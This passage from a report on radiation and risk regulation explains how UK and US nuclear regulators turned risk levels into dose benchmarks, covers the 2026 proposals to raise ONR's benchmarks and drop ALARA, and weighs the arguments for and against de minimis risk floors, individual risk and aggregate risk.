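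ONR has moved faster on the parts it controls. In July it proposed to rename its lower benchmarks "Regulatory Focus Levels" and to tell inspectors not to seek further improvements once a site meets them. In September it published a policy explaining that the law does not prescribe good practice. Both changes address the ratchet by limiting what inspectors ask for, but neither alters the company's duties under the 1974 Act.

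## Turning a risk level into a radiation dose

ONR's lower benchmarks are mostly radiation doses, because a reactor designer cannot measure a one-in-a-million risk of death but can calculate how much radiation a plant will give people nearby. To convert between risk and dose, ONR uses the linear no-threshold model, in which every dose adds risk in proportion to its size. Fingleton gives the usual factor, which is that each sievert, the unit of radiation dose, adds about a 5% chance of eventually dying of cancer. Everyday doses are in millisieverts, or thousandths of a sievert, and each millisievert adds a 0.005% chance, or 1 in 20,000.

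HSE's broadly acceptable risk is 1 in a million a year, so the matching dose is:

0.000001 ÷ 0.05 per sievert = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts, a year

ONR has used this figure as its lower benchmark for anyone outside the site fence while a plant is running normally.

A neighbour who receives 0.02 millisieverts this year has a 1 in a million chance of dying from it, probably decades later.

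The same sum works backwards, from a dose to a risk.

| Millisieverts a year | Where the figure comes from | Risk of fatal cancer from one year's dose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | ONR benchmark for people off site | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.08 | One transatlantic flight | 1 in 250,000 |
| 0.3 | Recommended maximum for the public from one planned source | 1 in 67,000 |
| 1 | UK legal limit for the public | 1 in 20,000 |
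| 2.7 | Average UK exposure from all sources | 1 in 7,400 |
| 8.3 | Average exposure in Cornwall | 1 in 2,400 |
| 20 | UK legal limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 |

The legal dose limit for workers carries the same risk as HSE's upper limit for workers, and the legal dose limit for the public carries half the risk of HSE's upper limit for the public. The average person in Britain receives a radiation dose 135 times the off-site benchmark, 99% of it from natural sources and medical procedures. On the linear model, that dose carries a higher risk than HSE would let an industry impose on its neighbours. The limits are still consistent, because they apply only to the dose a site adds.

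### Basic safety levels and objectives

ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles*, a guide for its inspectors, contains nine numerical targets for doses and accident risks. Each target has an upper value, the basic safety level, which corresponds to the top of HSE's tolerable region, and a lower value, the basic safety objective, which corresponds to the bottom.

Two of the levels are the legal dose limits of 1 and 20 millisieverts, which every site must meet. A plant that exceeds one of the other levels may keep running only if its operator has a plan to reduce the risk as soon as possible and can show that no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term. Otherwise ONR will consider closing it.

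Once a plant meets an objective, inspectors stop pressing for further improvements, though the operator's legal duty continues. An operator may also leave a plant above the objective if no further improvement is reasonably practicable.

For accidents, the permitted dose depends on how often the fault is expected. ONR sets the off-site level at 1 millisievert for faults expected more than once in 1,000 years, 10 millisieverts for those expected between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 years, and 100 millisieverts for rarer ones. A dose of 10 millisieverts carries a 1 in 2,000 risk of fatal cancer, so if the fault happens once in 1,000 years, the neighbour's annual risk is 1 in 2 million. A dose of 100 millisieverts once in 10,000 years gives the same annual risk. Allowing ten times the dose when a fault is ten times rarer keeps the neighbour's risk from any one such fault about the same.

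Some dose objectives are not based on a risk of one in a million. The objective for employees who work with radiation is 1 millisievert a year, which implies a risk of 1 in 20,000, or 50 times HSE's lower boundary. For other employees on the site it is 0.1 millisieverts, which implies a risk of 5 in a million. The regulator lowered its dose objectives in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, not because it had changed its judgement of how much risk is acceptable. ONR acknowledges that estimates of the risk had hardly changed.

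### Whether the stopping points became targets

Fingleton complained that companies and inspectors treat the objectives as requirements, so a rule about when to stop asking questions has become a standard to design for. He argued that this raises costs at every stage from design to decommissioning, with no meaningful gain in health.

Defenders of the system reply that the objectives do not bind anyone and only mark the point at which inspectors can stop their scrutiny. Fingleton pointed out that ONR's own document describes them as reflecting "modern standards and expectations", and that people naturally read a "target" or an "objective" as something to aim at. Fingleton's argument is stronger, because a company that wants a licence has every reason to meet a number that guarantees an end to the inspector's scrutiny, whatever its legal status.

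His comparison with other countries is less convincing. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), the expert body whose advice most governments follow, recommends that designers plan for a public dose of no more than 0.3 millisieverts a year from one source. Canadian and Japanese operators typically use between 0.1 and 0.3. These planning values, called dose constraints, are ceilings, and companies must still look for reasonable reductions below them. ONR's 0.02 is a floor, so it should be lower. The gap is evidence of excessive strictness only to the extent that British designers treat the floor as their limit in practice.

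Fingleton also objected that 0.02 millisieverts is less than a hundredth of what people receive anyway. This comparison is relevant to HSE's reason for choosing one in a million, which was that a risk that small does not make people change their ordinary behaviour. It is not relevant on the linear model, where an extra dose adds the same risk whatever the background. Someone who moves from an area of average exposure to Cornwall, where the ground releases more radon gas, receives an extra 5.6 millisieverts a year. A neighbour receiving ONR's objective dose each year would take 280 years to receive as much. Few people refuse to live in Cornwall for this reason, although health officials advise householders there to reduce high radon levels.

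The strongest evidence is the air filters that designers added to the Japanese reactor. The filters reduced the dose by about 0.0001 millisieverts a year, one ten-thousandth of the legal limit, which corresponds to an annual risk of death of 1 in 200 million. Even if a million people had each been spared that dose, the filters would have prevented one death every 200 years. The reduction was far smaller than ONR's objective, so a designer who treated the objective as a stopping point might never have added them.

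### Recommendation 6 and the new dose levels

Recommendation 6 would make ministers, instead of regulators, responsible for defining which nuclear risks are tolerable. Fingleton argued that this is a judgement about how society values the benefits and dangers of nuclear power. By his figures, one of Hinkley Point C's two reactors could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas. ONR cannot count this benefit when it judges a particular safety measure, but ministers could when they set the bands.

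Under the recommendation, the Environment Agency, which regulates radioactive discharges in England, would also presume that broadly acceptable risks are already low enough. Fingleton considered a "safe harbour", a fixed dose at which an operator would automatically have done enough, but preferred the presumption, which regulators could override.

In March 2026, *Government Response to the Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Shanks, 2026) announced an independent expert panel to review how regulators and industry interpret the bands. The UK Government asked the panel to compare nuclear regulation with practice abroad and in other fields that use radiation, such as medicine, to advise on the proposed presumption, and to consider whether HSE's framework is a suitable basis for nuclear dose targets. The panel could therefore recommend that ONR stop deriving doses from a risk of one in a million,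 but it could not propose changes to HSE's own boundaries, because other industries rely on them.

The panel missed its June deadline and does not appear to have published its findings by early December.

In July ONR proposed raising the off-site benchmark from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year, and the benchmark for employees who do not work with radiation from 0.1 to 0.5. For accidents, the lower benchmark would rise from 0.1 to 0.5 on site and from 0.01 to 0.1 off site. ONR wants to call these values "Regulatory Focus Levels", partly to stop companies reading them as targets.

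On the linear model, 0.1 millisieverts carries a risk of 5 in a million a year, five times HSE's lower boundary. It would match one in a million only if radiation were a fifth as dangerous as the standard factor implies, and ONR did not argue that it was. ONR based the new figure on likely doses around existing and modern plants, how accurately instruments can measure them, and the legal duty to restrict exposure, so the dose would no longer be derived from the risk level.

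This could complicate Recommendation 6. If ministers told ONR to presume that broadly acceptable risks were low enough, and HSE's boundary stayed at one in a million, the presumption would cover only doses up to 0.02 millisieverts. A plant that gave its neighbours 0.06 millisieverts would be below the level at which inspectors stop asking for improvements, but the presumption would not cover it. Ministers could avoid this by defining "broadly acceptable" separately for nuclear sites.

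According to ONR's *safety assessment principles consultation 2026* (2026), comments closed on 18 September and the final principles should appear in December. ONR said it would update its risk framework after receiving the panel's findings and was willing to revise the principles again if some changes were not ready in time.

### The American safety goals of 1986

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) arrived at a similar number by a different method. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, it set out to decide how safe a nuclear power station should be, and in August 1986 it published a policy statement with two general goals. People near a plant should bear "no significant additional risk", and the risk to society should be no greater than that of other practical ways of generating electricity.

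The NRC put numbers on this by comparing the risks from reactors with other risks people face. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from other causes.

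Americans then had roughly a 5 in 10,000 chance each year of dying in an accident and a 2 in 1,000 chance of dying of cancer. The goals therefore came to about 5 in 10 million for prompt deaths and 2 in a million for cancer. At a risk of 5% per sievert, the cancer goal equals 0.04 millisieverts a year, twice the dose ONR derived from HSE's boundary. The UK figure is also stricter because it applies to the most exposed neighbour, while the American goal applies to an average over everyone within ten miles.

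The NRC's method gives its number a clearer basis than a round figure would have, but the choice of 0.1% is no less arbitrary than one in a million. Taken literally, the method also has the odd effect of loosening the goal when other accidents become more common. US statistics count most drug overdoses as accidents, so a rise in overdoses would allow a reactor to pose a greater risk.

The NRC uses the goals to guide its rulemaking and does not require each plant to prove that it meets them. The goals also do not define a dose that is too small to regulate. The NRC tried to define one four years later.

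### "Below regulatory concern"

In 1985 Congress asked the NRC to find a way to exempt very weakly radioactive waste from the rules for nuclear waste. In the summer of 1990 the NRC published a much broader policy, which could also apply to consumer products, recycled materials and land that had once held nuclear facilities. The agency called exposures below its new floor "below regulatory concern".

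The NRC would consider exempting a practice if nobody was likely to receive more than 0.1 millisieverts a year from it, or 0.01 millisieverts for products that would reach large numbers of people. The total dose across the population also had to stay below 10 sieverts a year. At a 5% risk of death per sievert, that limit corresponds to about one death every two years from each exempt practice.

A dose of 0.1 millisieverts every year for 70 years gives a lifetime risk of 3.5 in 10,000. The NRC was proposing to ignore a risk more than three times the ceiling that EPA had set a year earlier for people living near chemical plants, and EPA's ceiling also counted cancers that people survive. Critics could think this threshold was too high without believing that all radiation was intolerable.

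Much of the opposition was about the exempted material, which companies could send to ordinary landfills or recycle into household goods without anyone having to monitor it afterwards. People might also be exposed to several exempt practices at once, each within its own limit. The policy's name made it easy for opponents to say that the regulator had stopped caring. Several states passed laws to keep control of the waste.

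The NRC suspended the policy in 1991 and tried to negotiate a new approach with its critics, but environmental groups would not take part. Congress revoked the policy in the Energy Policy Act of 1992, which also let states regulate low-level waste that the NRC chose to exempt. The NRC formally withdrew it in 1993.

ONR's proposed benchmark is the same 0.1 millisieverts a year. But the British site would keep its licence, monitoring and legal duty to reduce risk, whereas the NRC's floor would have allowed radioactive material to leave the regulatory system altogether.

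### The 2026 proposal to drop ALARA

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both the linear model and ALARA, the rule that companies must keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable". In July 2026 the NRC proposed to remove ALARA from its regulations but keep the annual dose limits and, as a working assumption, the linear model.

At present, a company that meets the dose limits must still look for reasonable ways to reduce exposure. The NRC argues that the word "reasonable" leaves too much to each inspector's judgement, which leads to inconsistent enforcement and to spending to reduce very small doses. It would replace the general duty with a graded system, in which set dose levels determine how a company must manage and measure exposure.

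Other parts of the proposal would make the limits themselves more flexible:

- Workers could exceed some annual limits under a planned extension, if the company took certain steps and their total over several years stayed within another limit.
- The NRC could approve exceptions to the public limit case by case, with suitable controls.
- After an unplanned dose above a limit, a five-year dose assessment would replace the present reporting criteria.
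- A single figure of 100 millisieverts would apply when companies analysed the accidents a reactor must withstand, in place of phrases such as "well within" and "small fraction of" a limit.

The last change makes the standard clearer, and the figure is the same as ONR's upper level for the rarest accidents of this kind. Removing ALARA is harder to defend if the linear model stays. If every reduction in dose lowers the risk, a company ought to make the cheap reductions, and letting it stop looking for them at a set dose means it will sometimes ignore them. The NRC's complaint about subjective enforcement holds whether or not the model is right, but clearer guidance on what counts as reasonable would also answer it.

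ALARA matters more in the United States because the limit for workers is higher, at 50 millisieverts a year. On the linear model, that dose carries a risk of 1 in 400, or 2.5 times the risk at the UK limit. When the NRC last rewrote its standards, in 1991, it intended radiation workers to face about the same risk of death as workers in other industries. Today's average US rate of fatal injuries, 3.3 per 100,000, corresponds to 0.66 millisieverts a year. The risks can therefore be similar only if most radiation workers stay far below the limit, and ALARA is one of the rules that keep them there.

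The NRC expects the changes to save industry about $9.5 million a year, and state and federal regulators nearly $1 million more. That is a small sum for a rule that covers every company the agency licenses. If the changes exposed 100,000 workers to an extra 0.2 millisieverts each a year, the linear model would predict about one additional death from each year's exposure. US agencies often consider it worth spending about $10.5 million to prevent one death, which is roughly the total yearly saving, so on these assumptions even a slight rise in doses would cancel the benefit.

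Webb (2026), in *Radiation Protection*, objected that the NRC was weakening its standards when the evidence supported stricter ones. Unions, public health groups and environmental groups in several countries are pressing their governments not to follow the NRC. Trump's order told the NRC to "reconsider reliance" on the linear model, so Webb overstated it in describing it as a call to abandon the principle that no dose is safe. But there is evidence for the concern about low doses. Richardson and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* in 2023 that, among about 310,000 nuclear workers in Britain, France and the United States, deaths from solid cancers rose with dose, even when the researchers looked only at total doses below roughly 100 millisieverts.

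The public had 45 days to comment on the proposal. Trump's order called for final rules within 18 months, by 23 November 2026. The NRC does not appear to have issued this rule by early December.

### The industry's call for a cut-off

On 26 November the World Nuclear Association, which represents nuclear companies, asked governments and the ICRP to set "a practical cut-off" below which regulators would make no further effort, but its announcement did not suggest a figure. The association also asked regulators to treat the linear model as only one input to their decisions and to consider other risks alongside radiation.

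The association argues that people accept large differences in natural exposure, while regulators regulate far smaller doses from industry. Natural exposure averages about 3 millisieverts a year worldwide and reaches many tens of millisieverts in some places. Yet companies must, for example, manage some recyclable material as radioactive waste, at considerable cost. The association's members would save money from a cut-off, but the inconsistency it describes is real.

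Its claim that clear evidence of harm exists only above about 100 millisieverts is weaker support. On the linear model, 100 millisieverts adds only half a percentage point to a person's risk of fatal cancer, so most studies would find no clear evidence of harm at lower doses even if the model were correct. A cut-off would still need a judgement about how much possible harm to ignore, and the NRC's 1990 policy failed when the public and Congress rejected the agency's judgement.

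## The reasons given for having a floor

A floor lets a regulator ignore a risk without asking how much removing it would cost. Its supporters give five main reasons: it saves officials' time, the risks are tiny compared with everyday ones, people already accept similar risks, nobody could detect the harm, and a fixed number makes decisions predictable.

To test these reasons, suppose a US town of 100,000 people has two contaminants in its drinking water. One comes from a lubricant in the pumps, and the water company could switch to a harmless lubricant at the same price. The other is arsenic from the local rock, and the company could remove the arsenic only with a $5 million filter. Each contaminant gives everyone in town a 1 in 2 million lifetime risk of fatal cancer, half the usual US floor.

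At that risk, each contaminant would cause one death every 1,400 years, or 0.05 deaths over 70 years. US agencies often value preventing a death at about $10.5 million, so removing either contaminant is worth about $525,000. The company should change the lubricant, because that costs nothing, and leave the arsenic, because the filter costs almost ten times the benefit. A regulator who compares costs and benefits would reach both of these decisions, but one who applies a floor of one in a million would ignore both contaminants and needlessly leave the lubricant in the water.

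### Limited time

Cyril Comar, who directed environmental research at the US electricity industry's research institute, thought that society was wasting resources on small risks while neglecting larger ones. In a 1979 editorial in *Science*, which Whipple (1987) reprinted in *De Minimis Risk*, he proposed that regulators eliminate any risk of about 1 in 10,000 a year or more unless it had clearly overriding benefits. They would ignore, for the time being, any risk of about 1 in 100,000 a year or less. For risks in between, they would compare the danger of acting with the danger of doing nothing.

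Comar's floor is ten times HSE's "broadly acceptable" line and adds up to about 1 in 1,400 over 70 years. But he made an exception for any risk that "carries no benefit or is easily avoided", which he thought regulators should eliminate however small. Under his rules, the water company would have to change the lubricant but could leave the arsenic. In Whipple's book, Joshua Menkes and Scott Frey reported this exception backwards, as if Comar had wanted to ignore small risks only when they had no benefit or were easy to avoid.

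Chris Whipple, a risk analyst at the same institute, agreed that agencies should concentrate on large risks and those easy to control. Whipple suggested calling risks below the floor low priorities rather than acceptable, which avoids the question of who has accepted them. This wording partly answers a critic at the 1985 workshop that led to the book, who feared that a floor would give small risks moral legitimacy they didn't deserve.

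Limited time is a good reason to rank hazards, but it does not fix the point at which an agency should stop. If the agency doubled its staff, it could work further down the list, so its floor should fall. The ranking should also reflect how much good the work would do. A phone call about the lubricant would prevent 0.05 deaths, while a year spent on a much larger risk that nobody can reduce would prevent none.

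The number of people at risk also affects priorities. Whipple tentatively suggested a floor of 1 in 100,000 a year for groups of under 1,000 people, 1 in a million for groups of up to a million, and 1 in 10 million for the whole US population.

### Comparisons with everyday risks

Comar also compared small risks with people's existing chance of death. In 1975 an American child aged one to four had a 1 in 1,425 chance of dying that year. An extra risk of 1 in 100,000 would have raised that chance by 1.4%, to 1.014 in 1,425. Wildavsky and Wildavsky similarly noted in *Risk and Safety* that the average American's chance of dying each hour is roughly one in a million, the same as EPA's lifetime figure.

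These comparisons show that the added risk is small, but they don't show that a regulator should ignore it. The lubricant causes the same expected number of deaths whether the townspeople's other risks are high or low, and replacing it is free.

A floor set as a percentage of existing risk would also vary widely with age. Suppose regulators ignored anything that raised a person's annual chance of death by less than 1%. On the 1975 figures, the floor would be 1 in 142,500 for young children but 1 in 6,700 for people aged 55 to 64, so a company could impose 21 times as much risk on the older group before regulators acted.

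Someone must also choose what percentage of the natural background to use as the floor. In *Science and Its Limits*, the physicist Alvin Weinberg described a Swedish suggestion to ignore exposures to carcinogens such as arsenic when they are below about 10% of the natural background. That rule might cover the arsenic in the town's water, but it could not be applied to the lubricant, which has no natural background. For radiation, 10% of the average natural dose worldwide is about 0.3 millisieverts a year, or 15 times the dose that corresponds to HSE's lower boundary.

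Some supporters of a floor make the stronger claim that people already accept risks of this size, but everyday risks vary too much to indicate a particular level. Wildavsky and Wildavsky list annual US death rates equivalent to about 1 in 6,700 for motor accidents and 1 in 5 million for lightning. Whipple observed that the public will worry about some risks below any floor and ignore others above it.

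People may also accept a risk for reasons that have little to do with its size. In *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a report for the NRC, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) argued that decisions about accepting risk are choices between alternatives, so no "single all-purpose number" can express what a society accepts. A commuter may accept a 1 in 6,700 risk from driving because the bus takes two hours, but can reasonably object to a far smaller risk from the lubricant because an equally good alternative is available.

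The commuter also chose to drive, unlike the townspeople, who did not choose what was in their water. Joseph Fiksel, another contributor to Whipple's book, wanted any comparison of risks to distinguish those people take voluntarily, those they accept in a negotiated agreement and those others impose on them.

The benefits may go to different people too. Drivers endanger one another, and in *Why De Minimis?* the legal scholar Matthew Adler (2007) argued that they are compensated for this danger by the benefit they get from driving, not by being allowed to impose the same risk on everyone else. If a practice gave people too little benefit, the risk would be unjustified even if everyone shared it equally.

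An everyday risk may itself be too high. Menkes and Frey objected that using existing risks as a standard assumes that "what is, ought to be". Governments spend heavily on making roads safer, so they evidently do not regard the current rate of road deaths as satisfactory.

Whipple thought that a comparison with natural radiation avoided two of these problems. Radiation varies from place to place, and people could reduce their exposure by moving but rarely consider it. They also don't seek it out, as they might the dangers of a sport. But this comparison would justify a very high floor. On the linear model, Cornwall's extra radiation carries an annual risk of about 1 in 3,600, almost three times the most that HSE would let an industry impose on its neighbours. People more likely stay because they don't know about the radiation, or like Cornwall enough to put up with it, than because they consider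 the risk negligible.

Comparisons help explain how large a risk is. They cannot establish a fixed floor, because whether a risk is worth tolerating depends on its benefits and the alternatives, which a regulator has to judge case by case.

### Harm that nobody could detect

Some supporters of a floor would ignore a risk if no study could detect its effects. Whipple saw a political advantage in setting the floor below the detectable level, because nobody could then identify a victim of an ignored risk. But he pointed out that the detectable level would depend on how common the disease already was.

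Suppose researchers follow 100,000 people exposed to a chemical. If the chemical causes a cancer that would normally affect only one of them, five extra cases would stand out, so the study could detect a risk of 1 in 20,000. If it causes lung cancer, which might affect 6,000 of them anyway, the number of cases could easily vary by 150 through chance. The study could therefore miss a risk of 1.5 in 1,000, which is 30 times as high and above OSHA's benchmark for a significant risk. A floor based on what studies can detect would also fall as research improved, because larger studies can detect smaller effects.

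Adler argued that detectability matters more to courts than to regulators. A court has to decide who caused a death, whereas a regulator tries to prevent deaths and does not need to prove what caused them. Detectability is also a poor guide to the size of a risk. A very unlikely cause of death may leave an unmistakable trace in the body. But if a pollutant raises someone's chance of cancer from 2 in 10 to 3 in 10, it may be impossible to tell whether it caused that person's cancer.

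*Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, which draws on a paper by Whipple, gives a better version of the argument. It suggests that a floor could settle, as a matter of policy, questions about tiny risks that scientists cannot settle with evidence. Agencies would then be under less pressure to produce scientific judgements about those risks. But an agency still needs an estimate to tell whether a risk is below one in a million, and scientists cannot check that estimate.

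This reason therefore works better for a floor on exposure, which a laboratory can measure. Fiksel recommended considering such floors. The FDA's limit for untested packaging chemicals is one such floor, although the agency still needed a target risk to set it.

### A number that is hard to bend

With a fixed floor, companies also know in advance what they must achieve to avoid regulation. *De Minimis Considerations in Health Risk Assessment* argues that a systematic approach would make regulatory programmes more consistent and effective. Of the five reasons, only this one calls for a fixed number, but it does not favour a particular number, because companies could plan around 1 in 100,000 as easily as around one in a million.

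A fixed number might also restrain officials who want to favour an industry or pursue their own agenda, but only if they cannot manipulate the risk estimate. Belzer's *The Peril and Promise of Risk Assessment* describes how OSHA used five mathematical models to estimate the cancer risk from cadmium, a toxic metal. At exposures near the proposed limit, two models gave a risk of around 1 in 1,000 and two gave practically zero. None had a better biological basis than the others, so whoever chose the model in effect decided whether the risk was significant.

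Adler saw no good evidence that risk estimates are harder to manipulate than cost-benefit analysis. He wrote that checking a risk estimate is vastly more difficult than checking whether a car is going at 55 miles an hour.

A floor can even make manipulation easier, because a small change in the estimate may reverse the decision. Doubling the estimated risk from the arsenic would bring it up to the floor of one in a million. Under a cost-benefit test, the estimate would have to rise almost tenfold before the filter was worth buying. Under the same test, any estimated risk above zero would justify changing the lubricant. But the company could manipulate a cost-benefit test by exaggerating the cost of a new lubricant, which would not affect a decision based on a floor.

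### What a floor adds to weighing costs and benefits

It is not obvious why an agency that can already weigh costs against benefits needs a floor. Adler argued that a perfectly rational agency would not need one. He imagined an agency that does not know everything about the world but can work out the consequences of its beliefs instantly and at no cost.

Such an agency would choose the policy with the highest expected value. For any possible harm, it would calculate:

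Value of a policy = *p* × (value if the harm happens) + (1 − *p*) × (value if it does not)

Here *p* is the probability of the harm under that policy. As *p* falls, the harm counts for proportionately less, but it never suddenly stops counting. Rounding a small *p* down to zero would usually lead to the same choice, occasionally to a worse one and never to a better one. In the town, rounding would not change the decision about the arsenic, but it would remove the reason to change the lubricant.

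Adler reached the same conclusion for an agency that cares only about health, and for one that believes people have a right not to be put in danger. If that right ruled out every risk to others, nobody could drive, but the agency can avoid this without a floor by permitting a risk when its benefits are large enough.

He described a polluting process that saves $70 million a year and kills ten people, with each death valued at $6 million. The savings are only 1.17 times the value of the lives lost, which is too little if people have a strong right not to be killed. If the process were 100 times safer, the ratio would be 117, and the process might be permissible. If the savings were also 100 times smaller, the ratio would fall back to 1.17 and the process would again be wrong, even though the highest individual risk would have fallen from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. On this view, imposing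 a tiny risk with no benefit is still wrong, as with the lubricant.

Adler thought the only promising defence of a floor was that it could save agencies time and money on analysis. An agency could estimate the individual risk first and carry out a full analysis only if the risk was above the floor. This shortcut is justified if the savings outweigh the losses from its mistakes. Tossing a coin or setting the floor at 1 in 10 would also save a great deal of work, but would fail that test.

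Suppose a full analysis costs $100,000 more than the initial estimate. It leads to a benefit worth $525,000 for a contaminant like the lubricant and changes nothing for one like the arsenic. If every contaminant below the floor is like one of these two, the floor is worthwhile as long as fewer than about one in five are like the lubricant.

The agency does not know that proportion in advance. To find out whether it can safely skip an analysis, it has to do the analysis, which incurs the cost it was trying to avoid. The standard theory for valuing information doesn't solve this, because it leaves out the cost of doing the calculations. Adler concluded that some floors are probably justified but that nobody has a good method for identifying them. *Against the de minimis principle* is more sceptical, arguing that any such threshold would either exclude risks that matter or be unusable by people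 with limited information and reasoning power.

The problem is less serious for an agency that makes many similar decisions. It could fully analyse 50 contaminants below the floor and count how many were cheap to remove. The choice of 50 would be a rule of thumb, but the count would give the agency some evidence for deciding whether to keep the floor.

According to Whipple, researchers at the UK's National Radiological Protection Board proposed a floor based partly on the cost of analysis. They considered the total dose to everyone exposed, measured in man-sieverts. For example, 1,000 people who each receive one millisievert have a total dose of one man-sievert. The board thought it worth spending £2,000 to prevent a dose of that size, but even a simple study cost between £1,000 and £10,000. Below about one man-sievert, the study would probably cost more than preventing the dose was worth.

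This reasoning sets a floor for total harm, so the matching individual risk depends on how many people are exposed. At $10.5 million per death, a $100,000 analysis cannot pay for itself unless it might prevent about 0.01 deaths. For each person, that is a lifetime risk of about 1 in 10 million in the town, but about 1 in 100,000 in a village of 1,000. A floor of one in a million would therefore be too high for the town and too low for the village.

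An agency could avoid the worst mistakes by checking whether a risk can be removed cheaply before ignoring it, as Comar's exception requires. Whipple objected that this would bring back the complicated questions about benefits and control that a floor is meant to avoid, but finding out whether another lubricant is available does not take a $100,000 study. HSE already expects companies to check this when their risks fall below its lower limit.

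Whipple thought floors were particularly useful where the law forbids an agency to weigh costs. If the law required the town to remove every carcinogen, the town would have to buy the $5 million arsenic filter unless the regulator could treat the risk as too small to count. The FDA faced a similar problem with livestock drugs under the Delaney Clause. But a floor that excused the town from buying the filter would also excuse the company from changing its lubricant.

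## Small risks to many people and rare disasters

If a chemical gave each of 340 million Americans a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of death, about 340 of them would die from it, or nearly five a year. If 100 people beside a factory each had a risk of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of deaths would be 0.01. A regulator that looked only at individual risk would ignore the chemical and consider controls on the factory, although the chemical would be expected to cause 34,000 times as many deaths. A limit on individual risk can also miss many small risks that add up to a large one for the same person, or a single accident that could kill a whole neighbourhood.

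### Expected deaths against individual risk

Adler (2005) argued in *Against "Individual Risk"* that regulators should base decisions on the number of expected deaths, or on another measure that depends on how many people are exposed. He compared a waste dump, a workplace chemical and a contaminant in drinking water, each of which gives everyone exposed a 1 in a million risk of death.

| Hazard | People exposed | Expected deaths | Chance of at least one death |
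|---|---|---|---|
| Waste dump | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Workplace chemical | 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| Drinking water | 100 million | 100 | Almost 100% |

A regulator applying an individual risk limit would treat all three alike. Congress required such a limit in a few laws, but in many programmes the agencies chose it themselves. They could have considered total deaths instead, as Adler found that federal programmes on accidents, as opposed to disease, generally did. Travis and colleagues found no strong link between the number of people exposed to a carcinogen and the likelihood that it was regulated.

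*Against the de minimis principle* adds that a floor can lead a regulator to ignore a death that is certain to happen. For example, if a practice is sure to kill one of 10 million people, and nobody knows which one, each person's risk is only 1 in 10 million.

Adler also objected that agencies treat individual risk as a frequency, such as the share of people with a given exposure who would die. Adler wanted them to use their own degree of belief, based on all the evidence. If scientists think a chemical is equally likely to be harmless or to kill 2 in every million people, Adler's approach puts the risk at 1 in a million, although neither possibility involves that frequency of deaths.

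The main reply to Adler is that an individual limit protects the people who bear the most risk. Suppose a regulator can fund only one of two controls. The first would remove a 1 in 100 lifetime risk of death from each of 50 people living beside a smelter, preventing 0.5 deaths on average. The second would remove a one-in-a-million risk from each of a million people, preventing one death on average. A regulator that counted only deaths would choose the second and leave the smelter's neighbours with their 1 in 100 risk.

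HSE calls this kind of limit equity-based because it assumes that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. Comparing costs with benefits sets no upper bound on the risk that one person may have to bear. Waisman (2026) points out in *At Risk with No Benefit* that someone who breathes a factory's pollution may get nothing meaningful from the factory, so a large benefit to others does not compensate that person.

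This reply is a good defence of a ceiling, which stops a regulator from sacrificing a few people to benefit many, but it does not justify a floor, which only determines which risks the regulator ignores. An agency could therefore keep an individual ceiling and count expected deaths below it. HSE's bands work roughly like this, since equity determines the upper limit and costs and benefits matter more below it. *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* similarly recommends individual limits where some people face relatively high risks, but warns that they can misdirect resources where a large population shares a low or moderate risk.

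Adler (2008) later proposed a way to include fairness in the calculation itself. A regulator would predict how each policy might affect the whole population, estimate each person's well-being, and rank the results with a formula that can account for how well-being is distributed.

### Many small risks to the same person

One hundred independent one-in-a-million risks add up to just under 1 in 10,000, EPA's ceiling for the most exposed person, and one more would exceed it. A regulator that assessed each risk separately could have permitted all of them.

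Mumpower (1986), in *An Analysis of the de minimis Strategy for Risk Management*, thought that a floor would usually be useful or at least harmless. In some circumstances, though, regulators could end up ignoring a much higher level of risk than the official floor. Mumpower therefore wanted to judge a floor by all the risks that would accumulate under it over time, not by whether each exemption seemed reasonable. If an agency exempts five new chemicals a year, each with a lifetime risk of one in a million, and everyone is exposed to all of them, their combined lifetime risk after 20 years is 1 in 10,000.

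*Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* gives the example of drinking water that contains hundreds of chemicals, none with a cancer risk above 1 in 10 million a year. If 300 chemicals each carried that risk, the total would be 3 in 100,000 a year, or about 1 in 480 over 70 years. The same chapter describes a single chemical that reaches people through air, water and food as a smaller concern, because one or two routes usually account for most of the exposure.

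One solution is to set the floor according to the number of hazards. To keep the total risk from 1,000 chemicals below 1 in 10,000, a regulator would need a floor of 1 in 10 million for each. Proposed floors for radiation have usually been higher than the FDA's for food additives, partly because there are far fewer sources of radiation. Another solution is to add risks together and limit the total, as EPA does at a waste site. The regulator must then decide which risks to add. It could include those from everything one factory emits, for example, or from everything in the drinking water, but either total would leave out some of a person's other risks.

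Simply adding the risks of individual chemicals can also exaggerate the total risk. Most US cancer risk estimates are upper bounds, and the true risks of 100 chemicals are unlikely to all be close to their upper bounds. Few people are exposed to every permitted chemical.

### Deaths that come together

Suppose 1,000 people live near a chemical works and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed by it in any year. If they would die in separate accidents, the works kills one person about every ten years. If the only danger is an explosion that would kill all 1,000 at once, the explosion happens about once in 10,000 years. Assuming that new residents replace those who die, both cases average 1,000 deaths every 10,000 years. Individual risk and expected deaths are the same, although only the second case involves a disaster.

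In its 1992 document on nuclear risk, HSE observed that people treat lightning as negligible partly because it generally kills only one person at a time. HSE named a 1963 dam disaster in northern Italy, in which water overtopped the dam and killed more than 2,000 people, as the worst accident in Western Europe since the Second World War.

Regulators compare such dangers using a frequency–number (FN) chart. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, *N*, and the vertical axis shows *F*, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least that many people. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the value by ten. The regulator draws a limit line and checks whether a site's curve rises above it.

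The slope of the line determines how much rarer a larger accident has to be. With a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. Høj's *F-N Criterion lines* shows that frequency multiplied by deaths is then the same at every point on the line. With a slope of −2, the larger accident must be 100 times rarer, so each death in it counts for more.

### The Canvey Island criterion

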